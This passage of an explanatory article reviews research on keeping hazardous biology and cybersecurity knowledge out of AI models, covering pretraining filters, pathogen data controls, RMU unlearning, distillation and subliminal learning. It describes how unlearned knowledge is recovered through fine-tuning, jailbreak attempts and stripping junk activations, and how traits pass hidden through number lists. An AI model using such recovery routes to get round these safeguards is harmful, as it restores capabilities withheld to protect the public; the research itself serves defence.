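These numbers measure only behaviour, and a model may refuse to explain something it has learned. The team tested whether models complied with harmful requests, whether they refused harmless ones, and how they did on general exams, but not whether rewriting had kept any hazardous facts out of the model. Since the aim was to preserve information, the rewritten pages may well have taught more of those facts than deletion would have.

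O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile these results with their own by suggesting that filtering works against precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They also tested some of the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that these didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation fits the evidence from both studies, but they present it as speculation.

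### Rewriting papers to make them false

*Deep Ignorance* tested rewriting as a way to damage a model's knowledge. The idea was that a model with false beliefs might be even harder to retrain than one that lacks the knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the WMDP biology papers in two ways. In one set, it introduced errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In the other, it changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The last stage of training included these documents.

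Training on the false documents brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, though the models seemed slightly slower to pick up the real material in later training. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazard questions, which is odd because a false statement shouldn't teach the right answer.

O'Brien and colleagues think the false papers may have made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the wording of the questions. They also suspect that the papers failed to create consistent false beliefs because Claude rewrote each one separately, so one paper might contradict another. The subtly altered papers may also have kept many true statements, which the models could still learn.

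Anthropic had earlier used synthetic documents to change a model's beliefs, so the approach may work with more careful planning. But a model trained this way might give honest users false information about biology in a confident tone.

Neither study tested the kind of rewriting that sanitized proxy data most needs, which would remove the hazardous facts, keep the rest of the science accurate, and leave text that still teaches something. The developer would then have to test what the model knew as well as how it behaved. There is very little evidence that rewriting withholds knowledge, compared with the evidence for removal and redaction.

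### Filters in released models

Several large developers have said that they filter hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of these statements gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. One example is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, for which the company reused its GPT-4o filters.

OpenAI did publish a demanding test of the finished model. It trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in areas that could help someone create a biological threat, and let it browse the web. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its own "High" level of danger. The further-trained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not far ahead of them.

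This helped OpenAI decide that it could release the model. But it provides very little evidence about the filter's effect, because gpt-oss differs from those other models in much more than its training data. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to compare gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made that kind of comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and tasks while trying to keep general coding skill. When tested on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, a version without these measures scored 90.5% and the released model scored 81.0%. The released model still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the new training added more hacking ability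 than the filtering removed.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that the company considers the model less capable at hacking than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. By the standard of not extending the frontier, a score of 81% may be acceptable, but it is still high for a model that anyone can now download from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

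### Why did Moonshot's filter do so little?

The scoring makes the effect of filtering look a little smaller than it was. Maier reports that a model had three attempts at each task, which pushes scores towards the top of the scale and leaves little room for a difference to show. The filtered model failed 19.0% of the tasks and the other version 9.5%, so filtering doubled the failure rate. But a random guess would almost never produce a working exploit, so chance is close to zero and the relative score is about 81.0 / 90.5, or 0.90. The same measure gave 0.67 in Anthropic's experiment.

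The stage at which Moonshot filtered probably mattered more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. According to Maier, the company removed security material at two late stages, mid-training (which uses more carefully selected data after the main pretraining) and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). So Moonshot probably did not repeat the original pretraining, and whatever K3 had learned about security from the web would have stayed in the model. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the flagged documents.

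The skill itself may also be hard to filter. Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security material in general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks, which teach a model to read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails, and keep trying. Exploiting a vulnerability involves much of the same work. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A model that good at coding may need little security training to hack. Jerry Wei gave a similar explanation for why narrow filters had changed Anthropic's models so little in chemistry and biology.

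The test also gave the model much of the information it needed. Maier says the model received the program's source code and a short hint about each vulnerability. This is similar to *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models did well when given abstracts. A test of what the model could recall about known vulnerabilities might have shown a larger drop, but it would have been a less realistic measure of danger.

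We can't tell from the published scores which of these explanations matters most. Moonshot could find out by applying the same filter from the start of pretraining. If the score then fell a long way, leftover knowledge from K3 would be the main cause. If it stayed near 81%, general coding skill would be the main cause, and no filter on security text could lower the score much. The experiment would be extremely expensive with a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, but running it on a smaller model could give a useful first answer.

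## Biology models trained without dangerous viruses

Biologists have already run such experiments, because models of proteins and genomes are often small enough to train from scratch many times. Some developers have also left viruses out of the training data for the models they release publicly.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so it can be written as a string of letters. Researchers train a protein language model by hiding some letters in a real protein and having the model fill them in. Genome language models work with the four letters of DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one of them, Evo 2, learns to predict the next letter in a sequence, as a text model predicts the next word. Neither kind needs labels describing what a sequence does.

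Training on many genomes still teaches a model a good deal of biology, because evolution tends to weed out harmful changes and the model learns which changes are rare. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues changed single letters around the starts of genes. Evo 2 assigned a much lower probability to a sequence when the change fell in the three letters that tell a cell where to begin reading. Its probabilities also reflected that cells read genes three letters at a time, and that a few organisms use a different code for "stop".

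### What harmless organisms can teach

Viruses use the same amino acids as the cells they infect. The same chemistry folds bacterial and viral proteins, and some protein parts occur in both. A model trained only on harmless organisms might therefore learn general rules that also hold for viruses. That would help a developer keep useful skills, but some of the ability the developer wanted to withhold could also remain after filtering.

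Skill learned from cellular proteins seems to carry over to viral ones only to a limited extent. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by 119 to 1 in the protein collection used to train the ESM family of models. When one of these models filled in hidden amino acids, its median perplexity was 3.2 on familiar cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral ones, where guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would give 20. On 1,723 cellular proteins released after the model was finished, the median was 5.3. The model therefore predicted new cellular proteins well but viral proteins badly, even though its training data included some viruses.

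Bigot and colleagues think viral proteins are hard for the model to fill in because they are rare in the training data and evolve under different pressures, with fast mutation and small genomes in which one protein often does several jobs. The model still did better on them than on scrambled sequences, so it had learned something that applied to viruses. Larger models did somewhat better, with the share of human-virus proteins they could fill in about as well as cellular ones rising from roughly 5% at 300 million parameters to 17% at six billion. The gains varied a lot between virus families, possibly because some families have more relatives among cellular proteins than others.

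### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

Unlike a chatbot, which can learn to refuse dangerous requests, a biological sequence model receives only a sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, points out that such models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse, so safety depends mostly on outside controls. Most of those controls stop working once the weights are public, which leaves the choice of training data as the remaining safeguard. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call filtering that data the default safeguard in this field.

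ESM3-open is the public version of ESM3, a protein model that handles sequence, structure and function together. Its developers removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, made up of proteins unique to viruses, proteins from organisms on a US government list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and close matches to these. They also deleted 14% of the keywords available for prompts, so that users could not request a protein by a term linked to viruses or toxins.

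To measure the effect, they trained a comparable model on unfiltered data with the same amount of computing. They tested both on results from deep mutational scanning, a laboratory technique that measures the effects of a great many single changes to a protein. Neither model is given these results. For each change, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the new amino acid and the original. If a model gives the original amino acid at some position in an enzyme a 60% chance and a substitute 1%, the researchers count that as a prediction that the substitute will do harm. They then rank all the changes twice, by the model's prediction and by the laboratory measurement, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

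Filtering lowered the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins. A correlation of 0.17 is about what researchers get from a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another in proteins generally, which contains nothing about any particular virus. The model's score for predicting the folded shape of viral proteins fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, apparently because folding depends more on rules that a model can learn from other data.

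The larger versions of ESM3 did train on viruses, according to Bigot and colleagues, and Brixi and colleagues list the largest as closed. ESM3's developers therefore ended up with a filtered public model and a fuller one they control, an arrangement similar to the one O'Brien later proposed for language models. Biohub's *ESM3* page also offers access through a hosted service, where a provider can at least see who is using a model.

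Evo 2 is much larger, with 40 billion parameters in its biggest version and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA in its training data. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They report that the model predicted the excluded genomes poorly. Its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, and its output was effectively random when testers tried to make it produce proteins from these viruses. It was competitive with the best models of a similar type on bacterial and human proteins.

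This is encouraging, because training on many viruses of bacteria evidently taught the model very little about viruses of humans. But the team did not train an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the exclusion made the model worse on harmless organisms. Some of the weakness on human viruses may also come from the difficulty of viral sequences, which unfiltered models handle poorly too. Brixi and colleagues also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

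Black and colleagues tested that warning by training Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out. The model became somewhat better at predicting human viruses that were in neither round of training. It also gained a weak ability to tell which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

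The result shows that the exclusion is not permanent, but the model recovered only modest ability. On unseen viruses, its improvement over a control model given extra training on viruses that infect bacteria was too small to be statistically reliable. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance. They tested only prediction, so the study doesn't show whether the model became better at generating viral sequences.

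### An unfiltered twin at every size

Maiwald and colleagues made the comparison that was missing for Evo 2. They trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered data, all for the same number of steps.

The four exclusion sets were nested. The widest covered all viral proteins plus close relatives from other organisms, and it removed 4.8% of the entries in the protein collection. The second covered only viral proteins, and the third only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes. The narrowest covered only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and it removed 0.11% of the entries. The two narrowest sets were tested only on models with up to 650 million parameters because of the expense.

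The team measured how well the model filled in hidden amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted contacts between amino acids. They scored the first by loss. They scored the second by the same kind of correlation as for ESM3-open, using 31 sets of laboratory results for viral proteins and 186 for others. The third ability concerns amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. A model that has learned about structure should contain information about which ones touch, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to identify touching pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein with L amino acids, they took the classifier's L most confident picks and calculated the share that were correct.

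The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the three-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on hidden amino acids | Clearly higher | Within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model |
| Correlation with measured mutation effects | Down by 0.124 | Almost unchanged |
| Share of the gain from scale that survived filtering | 36% | 99% |
| Correct contact predictions | Down by 2.8 percentage points | Up by 0.6 percentage points |

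None of the filters at any size changed the loss on non-viral proteins by more than 0.008 nats, which alters perplexity by less than 1%. This is about as clean a separation as any study of filtering has reported. It probably helps that databases already label proteins by organism, so a developer can remove viral proteins without judging how much of the content is hazardous, as they would have to with a web page.

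The third row of the table compares the smallest model with the largest. Without filtering, going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the correlation rose by 0.071, which is 36% as much. On other proteins, both versions gained about 0.23. The 36% is a rough estimate, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%, but even 60% is far below the roughly 100% for other proteins.

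Filtering had a bigger effect in larger models. At the three smallest sizes, it made no statistically reliable difference to mutation predictions for viral proteins. Filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at three billion. ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters, lost 0.11, which fits the trend quite well given its different design and filter. The gap widened because the filtered models improved more slowly with size than the unfiltered ones.

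The 36% also suggests that a model can learn something about viruses from harmless proteins. Maiwald and colleagues found that the two largest filtered models lost less performance at predicting whether a mutation would make a viral protein unstable than at predicting how well the virus would function. That agrees with the ESM3-open results on folding. A protein's stability depends largely on chemistry that all organisms share, while a virus's success depends on its host and its way of life, which a model can't learn from bacteria or plants.

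### How much did the filter withhold?

Filtering affected performance very unevenly across viruses. A single virus family accounted for most of the damage, measured by both loss and mutation-effect prediction. At three billion parameters, it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. The unfiltered models were best at that family. Where they were poor even with full training data, they had little ability for filtering to remove. Most of the rise in loss was also on proteins from human viruses outside the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. The filter is therefore less reassuring than the averages suggest, though a stronger type of model, with more viral knowledge to lose, might show a broader effect.

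Widening the filter brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from human viruses raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, or about 11% in perplexity. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries and raised the loss by 0.161 nats, or about 17%. A developer concerned mainly about human viruses could apparently get well over half of the effect by removing roughly one entry in 900. But the extra benefit of the wider filter grew with model size, and that filter barely hurt performance on other proteins, so performance gave little reason to prefer the narrow one.

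Further training on permitted, non-viral laboratory data restored part of the largest filtered model's lost performance on viral mutations. Training on the withheld data restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size, at modest cost.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may have affected some of the differences between sizes. They also stopped after less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have increased it. Their results may not apply to models that look up related proteins while they run, since the lookup could supply the missing data, as the abstracts did in *Deep Ignorance*.

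None of these measures shows how much a model could help someone cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such measures to harm for protein models. Black and colleagues add that average scores may be a poor guide, because someone with harmful aims can tolerate more failures than someone making a medicine. They would like tests designed to rule out a danger, which would have to be sensitive enough to detect it if it existed.

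### Controlling the data as well

Filtering an open model's training data is less useful if people can easily get the missing data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the most sensitive data at its source. It sorts biological data into five levels by how much each type might help a model learn a dangerous ability.

| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
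|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans behave | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

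For the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure environment. They would send their software to the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already do this with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not for training runs on the scale of large AI models. An independent board of experts would write the rules, which would apply to private companies and to scientists with government grants. Researchers would have a guaranteed timeline for decisions and a right of appeal.

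The rules would cover only newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that acting early matters because nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more loosely, as support for data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, so the researchers may not endorse every detail of the five levels.

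The proposal assumes that a model can acquire an ability only from data closely related to it. If models could work out how one virus behaves from data on others, controlling a narrow band of data would achieve little. Maiwald and colleagues' models give the assumption some support. When a filter removed only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mostly at those families. They remained about as good at the others, and data on the others did not make up for what was missing.

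This supports narrow controls, because withholding data on one virus family should limit what a model can do with that family while doing little harm to research on the others. Controlling the data would also strengthen filtering, because anyone trying to restore a missing ability would need that data. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could then release models openly with less concern and fewer built-in safeguards.

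This support is limited. Maiwald and colleagues filtered sequences, most of which are already public, while Bloomfield and colleagues place their strictest controls on measurements of how viruses behave. Bloomfield and colleagues believe that sequences alone reveal too little about properties such as how easily a virus spreads. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their proposed levels of control would need revising if this approach proved to work well in general. The finding about transfer comes from models of modest size and does not show how well a model can generalise within a virus family. If a model can learn enough about a virus from public data on its relatives, controls on new data will matter mainly for viruses whose relatives have been little studied.

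### What virology loses

Vaccine makers need models of viruses because a model that could predict the next important mutations would give them a head start. Twice a year, the World Health Organization recommends which strains the influenza vaccine should target, and manufacturers then have about six months to produce it. If the virus changes in the meantime, the vaccine may match it badly. *ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that from 2009 to 2025, influenza vaccines reduced the risk of illness needing medical care by between 19% and 60%, depending on the season.

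*Sequence-based protein models for the prediction of mutations across priority viruses* reports that predictions of viral mutations have already helped with surveillance and with designing vaccines and treatments in advance. But the methods that help are often specialised. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* found that general protein models did substantially worse on viral proteins than models built from collections of related sequences.

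Zhou and colleagues, many of whom work at the drug company GSK, tested general protein models on 79 sets of laboratory measurements from viruses. Predictions from the best family of models had an average correlation of 0.29 with the measurements, compared with 0.17 for ESM-2 and 0.21 for a simple substitution table. All of these models used data from before 2021, to keep the test results out of their training, and newer models do better. Even so, removing the viral knowledge from a model like ESM-2 would deprive virologists of a tool that does not work very well.

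The loss matters more at the start of an outbreak. The specialised models need many related sequences, which may not be available for a new or little-studied virus, and laboratory work can take weeks or months. A general model with broad knowledge of viruses could in principle make predictions from the first published genome, but filtering removes that knowledge. Black and colleagues warn that limiting these models may hold back vaccine design during an epidemic, when speed matters most.

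For now, virologists can repair a filtered open model themselves, because they have the data and the computing is cheap. Developers might eventually make this repair unnecessary by training virology as a removable module, but a laboratory that only needs today's models can probably manage without such a module.

Access controls that kept new data from people with harmful aims would also slow down legitimate scientists, who would have to apply for the data and often work in a secure environment. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that running such environments is expensive, and want governments to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use. They note that the US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. They propose guaranteed timelines to prevent such delays, but the board that would have to meet them does not exist yet.

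They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing then greatly benefits public health. This seems right, but it would come too late to help researchers prepare a vaccine before an outbreak. It would also depend on governments agreeing quickly that an outbreak was serious enough.

International cooperation may be the hardest part. Bloomfield and colleagues say the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since open data crosses borders easily. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) reports that rivalry between states already determines who shares pathogen sequences and on what terms. A country that suspects others will refuse it their data may become less willing to share its own.

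## Can a model that knows the hazard be cleaned, or teach a clean one?

Data controls come too late for a model that has already learned the hazardous knowledge. The developer can retrain it on a filtered corpus, which is expensive, or try unlearning. If unlearning works, the cleaned model could also teach a new model through its outputs, which would be a kind of sanitized proxy data.

### How RMU works

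The best-known method for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. When a language model reads text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles these activations when the text is about the withheld subject and holds them steady otherwise.

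The method needs examples of both. For biology, the withheld examples were research papers that Li and colleagues had used in writing the WMDP questions. The kept examples were Wikipedia articles. The researchers chose a random direction $u$ once and then trained the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{withheld text}} + \alpha \, \underbrace{\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}_{\text{kept text}}$$

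Here $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations at one layer before and after unlearning, averaged over tokens. The first penalty pushes the activations on withheld text towards $u$ scaled up by $c$. Later layers cannot use these large, meaningless values. The second penalty discourages any change on kept text, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The procedure trains only three layers, so it takes little compute.

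The table gives accuracy before and after RMU for three open-weight models of the time. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These results were impressive in 2024. Of three older methods, the one that most reduced Zephyr's biology score brought it down only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. RMU also preserved performance in college biology and college computer science. But the sharp drop in virology from the first version of the paper remained, and accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions also fell a lot. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify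 the loss of general ability.

The researchers checked whether the knowledge was really gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations barely beat guessing on the hazard questions. An automated jailbreak that succeeded against the original Yi model in under 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though they tried it on only one question from each subject. But because RMU had changed just three layers, they cautioned that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

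### Is the knowledge gone?

It helps to be exact about what removal would mean. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of a model that knows the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed this fact, the weights would look just as they would have if the right answer had been 1949. Nobody could tell from the weights which year was correct. In the notation of information theory, the condition is

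$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the original weights and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, had a model unlearn all of them, and then trained it further on some of them. If the model also got better at the rest, its weights must still have held those facts. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same further training. This held for all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU.

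The 88% figure slightly overstates how much the attacker recovered, because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, recovering 88% of that would mean scoring 52.8%, or about 79% of the original above-chance accuracy, so the attacker would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

RMU fails to remove facts even when it is allowed to damage the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger turned up its strength until accuracy on the kept questions had dropped to 25%. The model was close to useless by then, and the withheld facts still came back.

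Unlearning mostly worked better on facts that a model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods held up fairly well, with recovery below 35%, but RMU did not. Some tests of unlearning teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so that researchers can control what it knows. Such tests may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

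*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training. RMU had cut a Zephyr model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. More than one method brought it back above 60%, in some cases with very little effort and without giving the model any new hazardous information. A model trained only to refuse recovered to 57.3%, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. RMU's one advantage was that answers were harder to read off the model's intermediate layers, which agrees with what Li and colleagues had found with their classifiers.

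The Alignment Forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU works mainly by adding a lot of "junk" to the model's activations when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and restored a significant part of its knowledge, but not all. So RMU seems to do something deeper as well, but it mostly hides the knowledge. That isn't very surprising, because the formula above rewards scrambled activations and has no term for whether the facts are still stored.

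Hiding knowledge may be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, the situation Li and colleagues had in mind, but it is much less useful in an open-weight model. Hiding also fits with Rathi and Radford's finding that medical knowledge was harder to restore after redaction than after RMU.

### Which examples should the model keep?

At least part of the damage to virology came from the choice of kept examples rather than from entanglement. Li and colleagues had assembled harmless biology and computing text for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles. Kept text that was too close to the hazard tended to teach the model the withheld material again. Using Wikipedia instead meant that nothing in the training marked where ordinary virology ended and the hazard began.

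*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) builds a test around this boundary from 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. The harmful texts came from an existing collection of unsafe model outputs, and GPT-5 wrote harmless counterparts of similar length and detail.

Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both halves, then applied an unlearning method to the harmful half while trying to preserve the harmless half. Another language model rated the answers to new questions from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and for helpfulness. Kale and Harris call the difference between the two ratings contextual separation. A model that refuses everything or helps with everything scores about zero. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent, the simplest method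 in the table, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the harmful text.

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

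RMU did best of the four unlearning methods on this model, and achieved half the separation of a model that had never been fine-tuned on the harmful texts. Gradient ascent removed what was harmful, but also most of what was helpful. Well-chosen kept examples evidently aren't enough by themselves, since every method had a harmless counterpart for each harmful text.

Larger models did better. In the Qwen family, separation after RMU rose from 0.26 at three billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. The harmless-only version scored 0.56 at the smallest size, but Kale and Harris didn't train one at the larger sizes, so it isn't clear whether the gap narrowed. A developer could not have predicted from one model which concepts would separate poorly in another. "Automation", for example, was among the three best-separated concepts for most methods on the small Qwen model and among the three worst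 for every method on Llama.

I would be cautious about applying these numbers to weapons. The benchmark covers harms like fraud and disinformation but leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model might separate them partly by style. The ratings also measure behaviour rather than knowledge, as in *Safety Pretraining*. The original Llama model surely knew something about fraud, yet its harmfulness was only 0.08.

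### A fresh student for an unlearned teacher

If unlearned knowledge is still in a model's weights, a developer could try training a new model without reusing those weights. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Companies already do this to make smaller, cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a student can learn an unlearned teacher's behavior without also acquiring the knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights.

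They began with an idealised case, using models of 100 million parameters. One model learned English and Korean, and a second learned only English, with Korean as the withheld domain. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical, on Korean text as well as English. Then they trained both on Korean. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it, even though the two had behaved almost identically beforehand. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

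This shows that matching outputs is not enough to remove knowledge from existing weights, but may keep it out of new ones.

A developer who had a perfect twin would have no need to imitate it, so the researchers next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The procedure has two steps:

1. Apply an existing unlearning method to the trained model.
2. Train a student with random weights to match that model's outputs on ordinary, unlabelled text.

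The second step doesn't require sorting or changing the documents, because the teacher's predictions are the sanitized substitute. In the language experiment, the mixture included Korean, but the student learned to copy the teacher's uninformative guesses about it rather than the Korean itself.

Students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained only on the kept data. The same was true in arithmetic, with addition and subtraction kept and multiplication and division withheld. But a teacher's flaws carry over to its students. In arithmetic, RMU produced a teacher with 62% accuracy on kept problems and 6.8% on withheld ones. A method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and its students were more robust than the RMU teacher's.

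### What the student costs

Training a student from random weights takes roughly as much compute as training the model again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, a variant that needs less compute. The student starts as a copy of the unlearned teacher, partly damaged with random noise, and distillation then repairs the damage. More noise makes the result more robust but the repair longer, so a developer can choose how to balance robustness against compute.

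At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining would and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The reduced labeling is probably the greater attraction. The compute saving applies only to a developer who already has a trained model. A developer without one would have to train the original model too, and would do better to filter the data first if they could identify the hazardous documents.

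The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and it made unlearning of the WMDP subjects harder to reverse. But MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they stopped the repair too early, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining corpus contained. They may be right, but no published full-length run confirms it.

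Another reason to be careful about the comparison is that Korean made up half of the training data in the language experiment and looked nothing like the other half, while hazardous biology is a tiny part of a web corpus and shares its vocabulary with the biology a developer wants to keep. The teacher has to separate hazardous from useful biology correctly before a student can learn to do so, and the ConceptGuard results suggest that current teachers often don't. For a company that already plans to distil a model, though, unlearning first would add little cost.

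### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can be clean only if its teacher's outputs don't carry the hazardous knowledge suppressed in the teacher. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and others, showed that people can't always tell this by reading the outputs.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

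Cloud and others also built a toy version without language. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that play no part in the task. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, yet the copying moves the shared part of the network towards being able to recognise digits.

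Whether a trait passes from one model to another depends heavily on their starting weights. In the original study, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and others showed mathematically that if two networks start out identical and training shifts the weights of one, then training the second to imitate the first tends to shift its weights in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. Networks with different weights store information differently, so the same shift may not have the same effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments, which is consistent with the signal lying in statistical patterns rather than meaning.

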